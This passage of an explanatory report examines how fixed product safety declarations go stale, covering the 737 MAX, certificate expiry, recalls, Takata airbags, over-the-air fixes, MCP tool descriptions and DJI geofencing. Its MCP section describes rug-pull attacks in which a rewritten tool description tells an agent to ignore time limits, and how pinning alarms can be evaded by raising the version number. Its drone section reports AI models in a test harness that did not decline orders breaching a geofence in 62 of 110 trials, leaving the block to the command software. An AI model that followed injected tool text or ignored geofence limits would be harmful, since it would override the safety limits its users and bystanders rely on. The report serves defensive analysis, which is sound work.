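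The pilot's reaction time mattered much more under the new limit than under the old one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of international regulators, puts the stabiliser's speed under MCAS at 0.27 degrees a second. At that rate, the stabiliser would reach the old limit and stop in a little over two seconds, but would take about nine seconds to reach the new limit of 2.5 degrees. The design was based on the assumption that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved just over one degree under the new limit. A slower response made no difference to how far a single activation went under the old limit, because the stabiliser had already stopped, but under the new limit it kept moving until the pilot stopped it or it reached 2.5 degrees.

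The panel found no studies to support the reaction times in the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance. On the Lion Air flight, the captain pulled back on the control column within two seconds of MCAS first activating, but MCAS kept moving the stabiliser for ten seconds before the captain used the electric trim switch to move it back. Using the trim also reset MCAS, which could activate again five seconds later. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and considered them no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to undo each movement fully.

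KNKT gives conflicting accounts of the 2016 reassessment. In one chapter, it reports Boeing's position that pilots had tried the larger movement in the simulator at low speed and judged it less serious than the high-speed case, which set the overall rating. In its analysis and findings, KNKT states that the simulator tests never covered the full 2.5 degrees. In either case, the tests did not reproduce what happened over Jakarta, where a misaligned sensor set off several alarms as well as MCAS.

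The rating determined how much further analysis Boeing had to do. For a "Major" hazard, the company did not have to trace how individual faults could combine or how a single fault could cause the failure. Such an analysis could have drawn attention to MCAS's reliance on one angle-of-attack sensor, which read about 21 degrees too high on flight 610.

Boeing had therefore written down the original assumption, with a number, in a document it could edit. The regulators' panel found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some of the safety documents to cover the expanded function. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that a US inspector general similarly found that Boeing had given the Federal Aviation Administration no documents detailing the 2016 change. The agency's flight-test staff knew of the change,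 but key certification engineers did not. Pilots knew even less, because their manuals and training did not mention MCAS.

Replacing "0.6" with "2.5" in the safety assessment could have helped only by prompting someone to redo the analysis that depended on the old number, because the aircraft would still have had a single sensor and the same rating. The panel recommended that regulators consider adding such feedback to the certification process, so that a design change leads to a new review of safety and of what the crew must do.

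New instructions after the accident were not enough either. On 7 November 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered changes to the flight manual that gave pilots a procedure to follow if the stabiliser moved by itself. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, again after MCAS had activated. The design was still dangerous, and the procedure, like any warning, protected passengers only if the pilots recognised the problem and responded correctly in time.

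A heater could change in the same way on a much smaller scale. Its maker might test it for six hours at 1,500 watts, label it "Max-6h-cont" and later release firmware that adds a 2,000-watt "boost" setting. The same update could correct the label, but if no one at the company realizes that the label depends on the 1,500-watt test, the new firmware will still include the six-hour figure.

### Certificates that expire on a known date

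A digital certificate is a signed file that authenticates a cryptographic key, usually from a start date to an end date. Manufacturers install certificates in devices so that other software can check that a device is genuine, or so that the device can check software before running it. A certificate is a statement fixed at manufacture, though it does not describe a physical hazard, and it becomes invalid on a date that anyone can read in advance.

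In March 2025, second-generation Chromecasts and Chromecast Audio devices, which play video or music sent from a phone, stopped working for many owners. Phones could no longer verify the devices because a certificate in the chain used to authenticate them had expired after ten years, although the hardware still worked as well as before. Google advised owners not to factory reset the devices and began sending out a fix within days, but those who had already tried a reset had to wait longer.

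PCs faced a much larger expiry in 2026. Secure Boot, a feature of nearly every Windows PC sold since 2011, lets only software with a trusted signature run while the machine starts. Windows Central's *Microsoft just issued a Secure Boot warning for 2026* points out that Secure Boot's certificates had never expired before. The originals date from 2011 and began to expire in June 2026, and Microsoft prepared replacements dated 2023.

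Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), published in February, says that PCs that miss the update will still start and operate normally, unlike the Chromecasts. But each PC also keeps a list of startup programs it must refuse, including some that were once trusted but turned out to be unsafe. Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears* explains that Microsoft can no longer use the old certificate to sign additions to this list. A PC without the replacement certificate may therefore miss later additions and keep accepting a program that Microsoft has since banned. A separate certificate, which Microsoft uses for the startup programs themselves, remained valid until October.

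Petri's *Microsoft Refreshes Secure Boot Root of Trust Ahead of 2026 Certificate Expirations* calls the result a "degraded security state". These accounts describe what Microsoft expected before the deadline, not what was observed on PCs after it. The harm would be hard to observe anyway, because a PC that misses an update to its list of banned programs behaves normally until an attacker uses one of those programs.

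Most supported PCs were due to receive the new certificates automatically, and almost all those shipped in 2025 already had them. Some older machines first needed new firmware from their manufacturer. Microsoft (2026) was still distributing certificates on 29 June. Unsupported systems would not get them, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026*. These include Windows 10 PCs whose owners had not signed up for extended updates after October 2025.

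Of these cases, certificates have the clearest written assumption, because the expiry date is in the file and software can check it, though a Chromecast owner had little reason to look for it. Editing the date would break the signature, so the maker has to issue a new certificate and get it onto the device. The maker can do this only while it supports the product and the device can receive updates. An expiry date can also be a deliberate safeguard against old information, but the Chromecast failure shows that it can work badly if the replacement certificate comes late.

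### Too permissive, too strict, or the wrong action

Declarations that become stale in the same way can cause different kinds of mistakes. An expired date made phones reject working Chromecasts, but it may leave an old PC accepting dangerous software. For an agent, whether a stale declaration causes a wrong rejection or a wrong acceptance matters more than how it became stale.

A declaration is too permissive when it allows something that is no longer safe. "Max-6h-cont" becomes too permissive if the heater's connector overheats after four hours. Boeing's "Major" rating was also too permissive, because it allowed a less thorough analysis than the larger stabiliser movement needed. These errors can stay hidden for a long time. Ariane 4 flew repeatedly with the unprotected conversion, and each successful flight would have made the assumption behind it look sounder.

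A declaration is too strict when it forbids something that is safe. If the heater's maker fixes the connector but leaves a four-hour limit on the label, the agent will turn off the heating after four hours for no good reason. People notice this kind of error sooner, as the Chromecast owners did, because something they want stops working. It can still do harm, because a cold bedroom may be dangerous for a baby or a frail person, and owners who run into pointless limits may look for ways around all limits, including the useful ones.

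The remaining possibility is that the declaration prescribes the wrong action, and Ariane 5 is the clearest example. When the number grew too large, the inertial reference system followed its specification, which required the processor to shut down after any detected error. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that this decision "finally proved fatal". The rule made sense for a random hardware fault, since a healthy backup could take over. But this fault was a design error in software that both units shared, so both shut down even though their hardware was working. The Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data.

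Something similar happened to the pilots of the 737 MAX. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts an electric command that is moving the stabiliser nose-down, and pilots had good reason to rely on this. KNKT found that this cut-out did not work while MCAS was operating.

An agent that suspects a label's limit on running time is out of date can choose a shorter time, but a prescribed action may not have a more cautious version. Suppose a fan heater's label tells the agent to cut the power at the wall if there is a fault. New firmware then raises the heater's output and keeps the fan running for three minutes after each use to carry heat away from the element. If the agent follows the old label, the fan stops too and the heat stays inside the casing. Cutting the power sooner would not help, and the agent would need to know that the correct way to stop the heater had changed.

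## What do product recalls show about correcting safety information after sale?

When a manufacturer learns that a product is less safe than it first declared, the usual way to correct the mistake is a recall. The manufacturer tells a regulator and the owners about the hazard and offers a remedy, such as a repair, replacement, refund or software update. US regulators count how many products the remedy reaches, so recalls give a fair idea of how many products a correction reaches after sale. More than a year after a repair becomes available, about a quarter of recalled vehicles still haven't had it, and the share of household goods left uncorrected is probably higher.

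Most recalls concern a physical defect, but some correct the safety information itself. CPSC, the US consumer product regulator, lists "New Instructions" among its standard remedies, meaning the company gives owners a new explanation of how to make the product safe. The heater's maker would need something similar to replace "Max-6h-cont" with a four-hour limit. But new wording isn't always enough. In an August 2026 recall, a battery charger came with coin batteries whose packaging lacked the required warnings, and children could also reach the batteries inside the charger. The notice told owners to stop using the charger and remove the batteries.

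### From defect report to repair

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls in the United States, and its *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) sets out the procedure. The manufacturer first files a report that identifies the vehicles, describes the defect and explains the free remedy. It then has 60 days to write to owners by first-class mail. If the remedy isn't ready, this letter only warns of the hazard, and a second letter follows when owners can book the repair. The manufacturer reports its progress every quarter for two years and then once a year for three.

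Warnings can therefore reach owners before repairs do. For some defects, the manufacturer tells owners not to drive the vehicle, or to park it outside and away from buildings, until it is repaired. "Do not drive" and "Park outside" would each fit into one of Matter's 16-character fields, but nobody could have entered them at the factory because the defect was not yet known.

Repairs are usually available quickly, but large recalls tend to take longer. NHTSA (2026) found that 79% of vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025 had a final remedy within two months, but these covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles. About six million vehicles waited more than a year. In February 2026, more than 40 recent recalls had gone over 60 days without any remedy.

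Household products follow a different recall process. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) describes five stages for handling a suspected defect. CPSC staff open a case, decide whether the defect creates a substantial hazard, negotiate a corrective plan with the company, monitor the plan and close the case. The public normally hears nothing until the company has agreed to a plan.

CPSC allows 85 business days for the decision and another 90 for the plan or a public warning, so a case can take about eight months and still meet both limits. According to CPSC's *Agency Financial Report* (2026), staff met the first limit in nearly 91% of the more serious cases in the 2025 financial year and the second in 97.4%. A company that stops selling the product immediately can use a faster procedure. CPSC expects this procedure to lead to corrective action within 20 business days in most cases,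 according to its *2026 Budget Request to Congress* (2025).

These limits start when CPSC opens a case, which may be long after the first sign of a hazard. Product Safety Letter's *PIRG Urges Changes to CPSC's Recall System* (2026) reports that a consumer group traced one hazard from 2011 to 2025. The hazard was that straps on some above-ground pools could give small children a foothold for climbing in.

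Even a prompt notice may not reach the person using the product. Car makers can find most owners through state registration records, but heaters have no such register, and the buyer may have given the heater away. CPSC sends recall emails to more than 400,000 subscribers and aims for 24% of them to open each one, which would be about 100,000 people in a country of more than 330 million.

Some owners get the notice and still don't act. NHTSA suspects that people lose interest when they ask for a repair and find that the parts aren't available. They may also judge the risk too small to bother with. NHTSA's example is a recall for an incorrect tyre-pressure label. The notice may mention a crash, because an overinflated tyre can burst, but the owner sees only a trip to the dealer for a sticker. Corrections to safety information may be especially easy to ignore because the product itself seems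 to work.

### How many products the remedy reaches

NHTSA calculates a completion rate for each recall:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

The count of remedied vehicles includes those that a dealer inspected and found not to need the repair. To compare recalls fairly, NHTSA uses the rate in the fifth quarter of reporting after the remedy becomes available. This rate can be too high because the formula leaves out vehicles classed as "otherwise unavailable", which seem to include those whose owners the manufacturer couldn't reach. If a manufacturer recalls 1,000 cars, repairs 600 and can't find the owners of 100, the rate is 67% without those 100 cars and 60% with them, though all 100 may still be on the road. NHTSA can't check the manufacturers' figures independently.

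For household products, CPSC calculates a recall's correction rate by dividing the number of units that companies have repaired, replaced or refunded by the number recalled. Both numbers include units still in warehouses and shops, which are much easier to recover than those in people's homes. If a company recalls 10,000 heaters, collects all 5,000 that are unsold and repairs 500 of the 5,000 that were sold, its correction rate is 55%, even though 90% of the heaters in people's homes are still uncorrected.

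Real recalls show a similar gap. The *KID Recall Reality Report* (2024) from Kids In Danger, a US child-safety charity, separates products in consumers' hands from other recalled products. The older figures in the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) combine the two.

| Recalled products | Share corrected | What the figure covers |
|---|---:|---|
| US vehicles, 2023 recalls | 67.0% | Vehicles remedied by the fifth quarter |
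| US vehicles, 2024 recalls | 73.4% | The same |
| US child seats, tyres and other vehicle equipment, 2024 recalls | 12% to 57%, depending on the type | The same, for items of equipment |
| Household products, 865 CPSC cases closed in financial years 2014 to 2016 | 65% | All units, including unsold stock |
| Children's products, 34 recalls | 46% | All units, including unsold stock |
| The same 34 recalls | 22% | Only units that consumers had |

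CPSC's target for all consumer recalls in the 2025 and 2026 financial years is 43%, which gives an idea of what the agency considers achievable.

The household figures are less reliable than the vehicle figures, partly because companies often fail to report. Kids In Danger asked for 96 company reports and received only 34 with enough data. GAO found that only about 61% of firms had sent CPSC more than three-quarters of their required monthly updates, and a quarter had sent less than half. In one case, a single report covered ten months.

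Older vehicles are much less likely to be repaired after a recall. In recalls from 2022, the completion rate was roughly 80% when the oldest vehicle was a 2022 model and roughly 40% when it was a 2015 model. (NHTSA classifies a recall by its oldest vehicle because it doesn't receive separate counts for each model year.) New cars go back to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, while older ones change hands and go to independent garages. Delay also lowers the completion rate, from about 80% when the repair is available within 60 days to about 50% when owners have to wait a year. A declaration on a ten-year-old appliance is therefore more likely to be out of date than one on a new appliance, and its owner is less likely to receive a correction.

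A product's price affects both how people respond to a recall and how well CPSC's correction rate measures that response. GAO points out that if a company offers to replace a toy from a fast-food meal, a parent who hears about the hazard may throw the toy away instead. The parent has removed the danger, but CPSC counts the toy as uncorrected. A low correction rate for cheap products may therefore partly reflect people throwing them away. People have more reason to claim a refund on an expensive product, so the same low rate is more worrying for a costly heater than for a plastic toy.

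### Takata: a hazard that grows with age and climate

An airbag inflator burns a solid propellant to fill the bag with gas in a fraction of a second. Takata, a Japanese supplier, used ammonium nitrate as the propellant in inflators for many car makers. Over the years, moisture seeped into some of them, and repeated heating and cooling damaged the propellant. Damaged propellant burns too fast, so the pressure can burst the metal housing and throw fragments at the car's occupants. These ruptures have killed at least 28 people in the United States.

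The statement "deploys safely" could therefore be true of a new inflator and of a ten-year-old one in a cool, dry place, but false of a ten-year-old one on the humid coast of the Gulf of Mexico. Age and climate made the difference, not a firmware update or a change of use. A factory test would have caught manufacturing faults, but not damage that takes a decade to develop.

NHTSA treated an inflator's safety as dependent on its age and the climate it had been exposed to. Replacement parts were scarce, so it created a schedule that gave priority to older vehicles and those with long exposure to heat and humidity. From 2016, the schedule also covered inflators that were probably still safe but that NHTSA expected to become dangerous later. Some early repairs used new inflators with the same propellant, which reduced the risk for several years but eventually needed replacing too.

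A machine-readable declaration could include such conditions by giving the date of manufacture, a maximum age for a hot and humid climate, and a longer one for a cool climate. Software could then use the date and the car's location to work out when the statement stopped applying, without any message from the manufacturer. But this works only if someone knows about the ageing when the declaration is written. Takata's problem came to light through ruptures in older cars, when the original inflators were already in millions of vehicles.

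The most dangerous cars were also the hardest to get repaired. The Takata recalls covered vehicles up to 20 years old, and those still unrepaired in NHTSA's figures were mostly older models. Between 2010 and 2022, Mercedes-Benz completed 70.2% of its other recall repairs by the fifth quarter but only 12.2% of its Takata repairs. Land Rover was the only major manufacturer whose Takata rate wasn't lower than its rate for other recalls. Vehicle age and parts shortages both contributed to the low Takata rates, and NHTSA can't separate their effects. Completion improved considerably after 2018, with more outreach to owners and incentives for repairs.

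### When the remedy is software

A software remedy can arrive without the owner doing anything. It doesn't need an appointment, a spare part or a parcel, so it avoids several of the steps at which owners drop out of other recalls. It does need a connected device, a manufacturer that supports the device and a fault that software can fix. An update may change how the product behaves, impose a new limit or add a warning, and only the warning depends on a person or an agent to act on it.

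The Nest Protect smoke and carbon monoxide alarm originally let people silence it by waving a hand underneath. In early 2014, Nest found in testing that other movements near the alarm could trigger this feature, called Nest Wave, and delay the warning in a real fire. Nest stopped selling the alarm in April and turned off Nest Wave over the internet. The formal US recall in May covered about 440,000 alarms.

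The update stopped the alarm from responding to a wave, which made it safer whether or not owners read anything. Any printed guide that described the gesture was now wrong, but the error was harmless because someone who waved at the alarm would find that it kept sounding. Alarms without an internet connection kept the dangerous feature, so Nest told their owners to connect them or return them for a refund. The recall covered 440,000 alarms, but that figure doesn't show how many received the update.

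Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note 7 in September 2016, a few weeks after its launch, because batteries were catching fire. It gave the replacement phones a green battery icon to distinguish them from the originals. Some of the replacements then caught fire too, because of a different fault in batteries from a second supplier. The icon was a safety declaration that Samsung could edit and had only just issued, but it was wrong because the company had misjudged the extent of the problem.

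Samsung ended production in October and began limiting charging through updates, including one that capped the battery at 60% in several countries. The US recall covered 1.9 million phones. By December, about 93% of them had been returned, and Samsung announced an update that would stop the remaining 130,000 or so from charging at all. By January 2017, it had recovered 96% of the roughly three million phones sold worldwide.

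Those percentages are for returned phones, not installed updates. A full refund on an expensive phone and airline bans gave owners strong reasons to respond, and mobile operators could identify many of them. Even so, several per cent kept a phone that could catch fire. The charging limits were for these people, who had probably heard the warnings and ignored them.

The US operator Verizon at first refused to distribute the final update, arguing that customers might have no other phone during the holidays and could be unable to call for help in an emergency. It later agreed to send the update in January. A phone that won't charge can endanger someone who relies on it, just as a heater that won't run on a freezing night can.

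In 2025, over-the-air updates were all or part of the remedy for recalls covering 4.4 million US vehicles, about 15% of all vehicles recalled that year. The 2024 figure was 6.8 million. Ford accounted for about 2.4 million of the 2025 total. One of its large recalls that year was for software that could delay, freeze or blank the reversing camera's picture.

The share of recalled vehicles that can be fixed by an over-the-air update varies greatly with the kind of defect. Auto Remarketing's *Despite fewer recall campaigns, number of recalled vehicles soars in Q1* reports that 49% of vehicles recalled in the first quarter of 2026 were eligible for such a fix, most of them in a single Ford recall. The figure comes from BizzyCar, a company that helps dealers manage recalls. In the second quarter, the share fell to 3.1% because most of the recalls involved physical parts such as tyres, seat belts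 and steering, according to BizzyCar's *Quarterly Recall Report* (2026). Both figures count vehicles that an update could fix, some of which may never have received one.

For the share actually reached, Tesla's older recalls provide better evidence. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* gives the results after eight quarters of reporting. Tesla handled its five largest recalls on the 2025 list over the air:

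| Vehicles recalled | What the update corrected | Completed |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1,096,762 | How windows reverse when something is in the way | 99.3% |
| 362,758 | How the driver-assistance software behaves at junctions and when speed limits change | 96.5% |
| 321,628 | Tail lights that sometimes failed to come on | 98.3% |
| 54,676 | A missing warning for low brake fluid | 99.1% |
| 29,348 | How the front passenger airbag deploys | 99.7% |

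These completion rates are far above the average for vehicles. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the cars were fairly new and newer cars also have higher completion rates in ordinary recalls. NHTSA also advises against comparing manufacturers, because their recalls differ in many ways. But even recalls of vehicles up to three years old average only about 84% completion, so the delivery method probably explains much of the difference.

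Installing a recall update doesn't always fix the problem. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The update added alerts and strengthened existing ones, but these worked only if drivers responded. Four months later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was enough, after crashes involving cars that already had it.

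The heater's maker could likewise send either an enforced four-hour limit or just a corrected label. If the heater has no network connection, the maker can send neither and has to rely on an ordinary recall, unless the agent can find the recall notice on its own.

### Recall databases that software can query

An agent can learn of a recall without waiting for a letter or new firmware, because regulators publish recalls in forms that software can read. CPSC offers a news feed and a free web service that returns each recall with separate fields for the product, hazard, remedy and seller. An agent could query the web service once a day and collect every new notice about heaters.

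NHTSA lets people look up recalls by make, model and model year, or by vehicle identification number (VIN), a 17-character code unique to each vehicle. The VIN lookup shows whether that particular car still needs a recall repair. The European Union's Safety Gate publishes national authorities' alerts about dangerous products, with fields for brand, model, batch number and barcode.

The VIN lookup comes closest to what an agent needs. A car maker knows which VINs left the factory with a faulty part and which have since had the repair, so the lookup can show whether a particular car still needs the repair at the time of the search. It can miss recalls, because small manufacturers may not take part and a new recall may appear before the manufacturer has identified every affected vehicle. Household products have no common equivalent for this lookup.

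### Why an agent may not find the right notice

Recall notices for household products are written mainly for people who can turn the product over and read the sticker. A typical notice gives a brand, a model number, a range of date codes, a colour and the shops that sold the product. Even in a structured database, some of these details may be in a written description while the model or barcode field is empty. A language model can read the description, but it still has to match it to a product in the house.

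A Matter device reports a vendor number and a product number, which recall notices don't normally include. It can optionally report its serial number, part number and date of manufacture. Suppose a notice covers a heater with the printed model number "KW-15" and date codes from October 2024 to March 2025, but the agent sees only a vendor number, a product number and the name "Bedroom heater". It may be able to find the model on the manufacturer's website, but not the date code, so it has to ask the owner to read the sticker.

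An older heater on a smart plug is even harder to check for recalls, because the heater has no network connection and the plug reports only its own maker and model. A search may correctly find no recalls for the plug even if the heater has a serious defect. The agent would need a record of what the owner has connected, and that record becomes wrong as soon as somebody swaps the heater for a lamp.

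Matching a product to a recall too loosely causes different problems from matching it too strictly. An agent that matches on the brand alone may refuse to run a safe heater because the same company recalled a toaster, while one that requires an exact serial number will miss recalls that describe products only by model and date. An uncertain match is at least a good reason to ask the owner, though how much evidence an agent should require before it acts is a separate question.

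An empty search result is also weak evidence. During the months when CPSC is investigating a defect and negotiating with the company, the database contains nothing about the defect. The heater's maker might already know that the connector overheats after four hours, and may have a legal duty to report it, while a daily search still returns no recalls. An agent could reasonably conclude that no recall has been published, but not that the six-hour label is still correct.

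Repairs cause the opposite problem. Suppose the owner returns the recalled heater and gets the same unit back with a new connector. Its model number, serial number and date code still match the notice, and CPSC's database doesn't record repairs to individual units. The agent would keep treating the heater as dangerous unless the owner or the manufacturer told it about the repair.

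## What does freezing a declaration protect, and what does it cost?

Freezing a declaration prevents anyone, including an attacker, a careless installer or the maker, from loosening it after the sale. A frozen declaration also gives investigators a record of what the maker said, stays as certifiers approved it, and remains readable without a network. The drawback is that a mistake in it can't be corrected in any home and lasts as long as the product, whereas recalls and updates reach some homes, though not all.

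Some of these benefits don't require freezing the declaration. An archive can preserve the record, and a stored copy works offline. Protection from harmful changes is harder to get without freezing, because any mechanism that lets a maker correct a label may also be open to abuse.

### Tools that change after approval

An agent that uses tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) relies on tool descriptions that the server's operator can rewrite after a user has approved them. Suppose a user approves a smart-home tool that "turns on the heater for up to six hours". A month later, somebody breaks into the server and adds an instruction to the description to ignore time limits, and the agent has no reason to trust the new text less than the old.

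Security researchers call this a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several variants. An attacker can swap the description after a security review, redirect the connection to another server, or add a back door to the code without changing the description. A series of small changes can also turn a harmless tool into a malicious one without any single change looking alarming. According to the catalogue, MCP applications don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

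Pinning defends against this because the application can refuse a tool whose description no longer matches the approved hash, or ask the user to approve the new text. Developers also pin the server's software version so that each installation fetches the release somebody reviewed.

Changes are common enough to make freezing worthwhile. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed silently, meaning their names and identifiers stayed the same while a description or a destination changed. A further measure, closer to a rug pull, found that 4.2% had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

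The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts any rewording of a description as a silent change. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found that only 3.3% of servers changed their description within 30 days. Both studies measured only the short public descriptions in the registry, so they could not detect changes to the tool descriptions that agents read.

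Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers for obvious hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none. The scanner would have missed disguised instructions, and it recovered tool definitions from only about a third of the code repositories. Even so, most changes that pinning catches are probably harmless.

Pinning is tiresome to use because legitimate updates also set off the alarm for changed descriptions. The trackr.live blog post *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* describes the first week of tuning such an alarm, when the noise comes from developers' own updates. If a maintainer rewords three descriptions between versions 1.4.2 and 1.5.0, the alarm goes off three times, and the hashes look the same as they would after an attack. The post recommends sending changes that come with a new version number for routine re-approval, and raising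 an urgent alarm only when the description changes and the version doesn't. This cuts the noise, but an attacker who controls the server could avoid the urgent alarm by raising the version number too.

Pinning a version doesn't guarantee that the tool will behave as before. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to tools on 16 MCP servers at different times and compared the answers. Partway through, the researchers had to reinstall four of the servers. They used the exact versions they had recorded, but three tools then responded differently. The differences were trivial changes to the wording of error messages from a software library that nobody had pinned, but an unpinned library could also introduce a more serious change.

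The heater has the same weakness, because freezing its label doesn't stop new firmware from raising its power.

### A record for investigators and certifiers

Jang-woo's main argument for fixed labels is that they let investigators trace responsibility after an accident. If the heater's label can't change, an investigator can read what the maker declared, provided the heater survives the fire. A maker that can edit the label could shorten the limit after the accident and claim it had always been four hours.

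The MCP registry keeps earlier versions of each server's entry, but Kraishan found that none of its 72,606 version records includes the tool definitions. An investigator therefore couldn't use the registry to find out which tool definitions an agent had read on the day of an accident.

The registry could fix this by keeping old definitions without banning new ones. Bharti reconstructed 120 dated states of the registry from copies that a program had saved whenever it found a change. A dated copy held by somebody other than the maker would also help the heater's investigator, and it would survive a fire that destroyed the heater. It could also include later advisories. A frozen label records only what the maker said at manufacture, so it can't show whether the maker learned about the overheating connector two winters later and warned anyone.

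Certifiers also need a fixed text. A laboratory might test the heater, read its label and approve the two together. If the maker changes the label the next day, the approval no longer covers what the agent reads. Kraishan found that at least half of the MCP servers that changed at all first did so within a day, so a review can quickly become out of date.

Bharti measured this problem in a screening service that judges the registry's descriptions. Of its 18,543 current verdicts in July 2026, 747 (4%) applied to text that was no longer published. In 368 of these cases, the publisher had changed the description after the service judged it. In the other 379, the service had judged old text because its own copy of the registry was out of date.

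Freezing every description would have prevented both kinds of error, but Bharti chose a less drastic remedy. The service now links each verdict to a hash of the exact text it judged, and marks the verdict as stale when the published text no longer matches. A laboratory could do the same with the heater's label. The certificate would apply to one wording, and the maker could still publish another and have it tested.

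A frozen text can also give a certifier false confidence if the product changes, as MCAS did after Boeing rated its hazard.

### DJI loosens its own limits

A maker may want to loosen a limit for reasons other than new safety evidence, such as customer complaints or support costs. Freezing the declaration protects users and bystanders from such decisions, although some of those decisions may be good.

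DJI, the world's largest drone maker, introduced a geofencing system in 2013. A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that the drone compares with its own position. DJI's drones would not take off inside a no-fly zone, and they slowed and hovered if they reached the edge of one in flight (Popular Science, *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*).

DJI used updates to extend these limits after sale. In January 2015, after one of its drones crashed at the White House, the company released an update that blocked flights over Washington and around more than 10,000 airports. Fortune (2015) reported that owners of most models could decline the update but would miss later features.

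Ten years later, DJI used an update to do the opposite. On 13 January 2025, it began replacing its no-fly zones in the United States with "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the pilot's app shows an alert but the pilot can fly on (DJI, 2025). Owners get the new map by connecting the app to the internet and tapping "Update". In the terms of ISO 12100, DJI replaced a protective measure with information for use, the least reliable of the three steps.

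One of DJI's reasons was that the old limits were sometimes wrong. They followed an international standard for the airspace around airports, and that standard didn't always match official Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) data. In a second post, DJI acknowledged that the mismatch had left pilots unsure where it was safe to fly.

The limits also delayed flights that the FAA had already approved. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, described the problem to Hollister in a Verge interview, *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying*. A pilot could get instant permission from the FAA's automated system and then have to wait for a person at DJI to unlock the drone. Welsh estimated that about half of US urban areas are in controlled airspace, so a roof inspector could easily miss an approved time slot. Firefighters helping in an unfamiliar area sometimes lost minutes or hours.

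DJI couldn't point to a death or injury that such a delay had caused, although Wayne Baker, its director of public safety integration, thought it reasonable to infer some harm. Welsh denied that the aim was to save money but said the burden on staff had been growing "exponentially".

DJI's more general argument was that operators are responsible for obeying airspace rules. The FAA also holds them responsible, and it doesn't require geofencing. Welsh compared a drone to a Cessna, which doesn't prevent its pilot from entering restricted airspace. Welsh also argued that a geofence was "never going to stop a bad actor", because anyone could wrap the drone's satellite receiver in tin foil.

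Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, disagreed. In posts quoted in Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), he wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing based on risk had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He was most worried about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. That concern is a good answer to the tin-foil argument, because a beginner who drifts towards an airport by mistake won't have covered the receiver with foil.

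Critics also pointed out that drones under 250 grams don't have to broadcast Remote ID, a signal that works like a number plate. DJI had argued that authorities could now use it to identify drones. Days before DJI's announcement, one of its drones weighing under 250 grams damaged the wing of a plane fighting wildfires in Los Angeles.

The collision is weak evidence against the change, because it happened under the old system. DJI had set up a zone over the fires that pilots could unlock themselves, so that firefighters could still fly their own drones.

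Evidence from after the change is also limited. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a university study for the FAA, predicted more flights into protected airspace, but its data predate DJI's update. Magill (2026), in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, reports FAA figures of 617 sightings near airports from April to June 2025 and 601 in the same months of 2026. The doubling in the headline compares spring with winter, and sightings usually rise in warm weather.

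These numbers don't show a continuing rise, but both date from after the update, so they can't show whether it caused a jump. A fair test would need figures from 2024 and an estimate of how many people were flying. Many sightings also remain unconfirmed, and airport reports don't cover prisons or power stations. DJI said that similar changes in Europe had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but it gave no figures.

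If DJI had frozen its map in 2013, it could not have removed the no-fly zones in 2025. It also could not have added the Washington zone in 2015 or corrected boundaries that differed from the FAA's. A freeze would have blocked both parts of the 2025 update, which replaced inaccurate boundaries with official ones and stopped enforcing them.

Letting owners decline an update gives them some protection against the maker, but it does little for anyone else. A no-fly zone mainly protects people in other aircraft and on the ground, who have no say in whether a drone's owner accepts an update. The heater's label likewise protects the neighbours in a block of flats, who will never see it.

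Freezing only the declaration would not have kept drones out of these areas either. Suppose an AI agent were flying a drone with a permanent "No-fly-airport" label, and DJI then removed the geofence from the software. The agent could still read the restriction, but nothing would stop the drone if the agent ignored it. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) reports 110 trials in which AI models received orders that conflicted with a geofence. The models declined in 48 trials, and in the other 62, more than half, the software that passed commands to the drone blocked the command. Newer models may decline more often.

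### Limits that work without a network

A declaration stored in the product remains available when the internet is down or the maker has gone out of business. A file on the maker's server, such as a Manufacturer Usage Description, is unavailable in those cases unless the controller has kept a copy.

DJI stored its permanent flight restriction zones in a map on the drone, but a temporary restriction over a wildfire reached only drones whose owners went online after DJI issued it. Welsh called such temporary restrictions "even less reliable" than ordinary geofencing.

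But the permanent map couldn't have included the fire, because nobody knew in advance where it would be. Working offline requires a local copy, but that copy doesn't have to be permanent. A heater could keep "Max-6h-cont" in its own memory through a two-week internet outage and accept "Max-4h-cont" when the connection returned. The agent would use the old limit during those two weeks, which is better than having no limit.

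### How permanent mistakes affect users and makers

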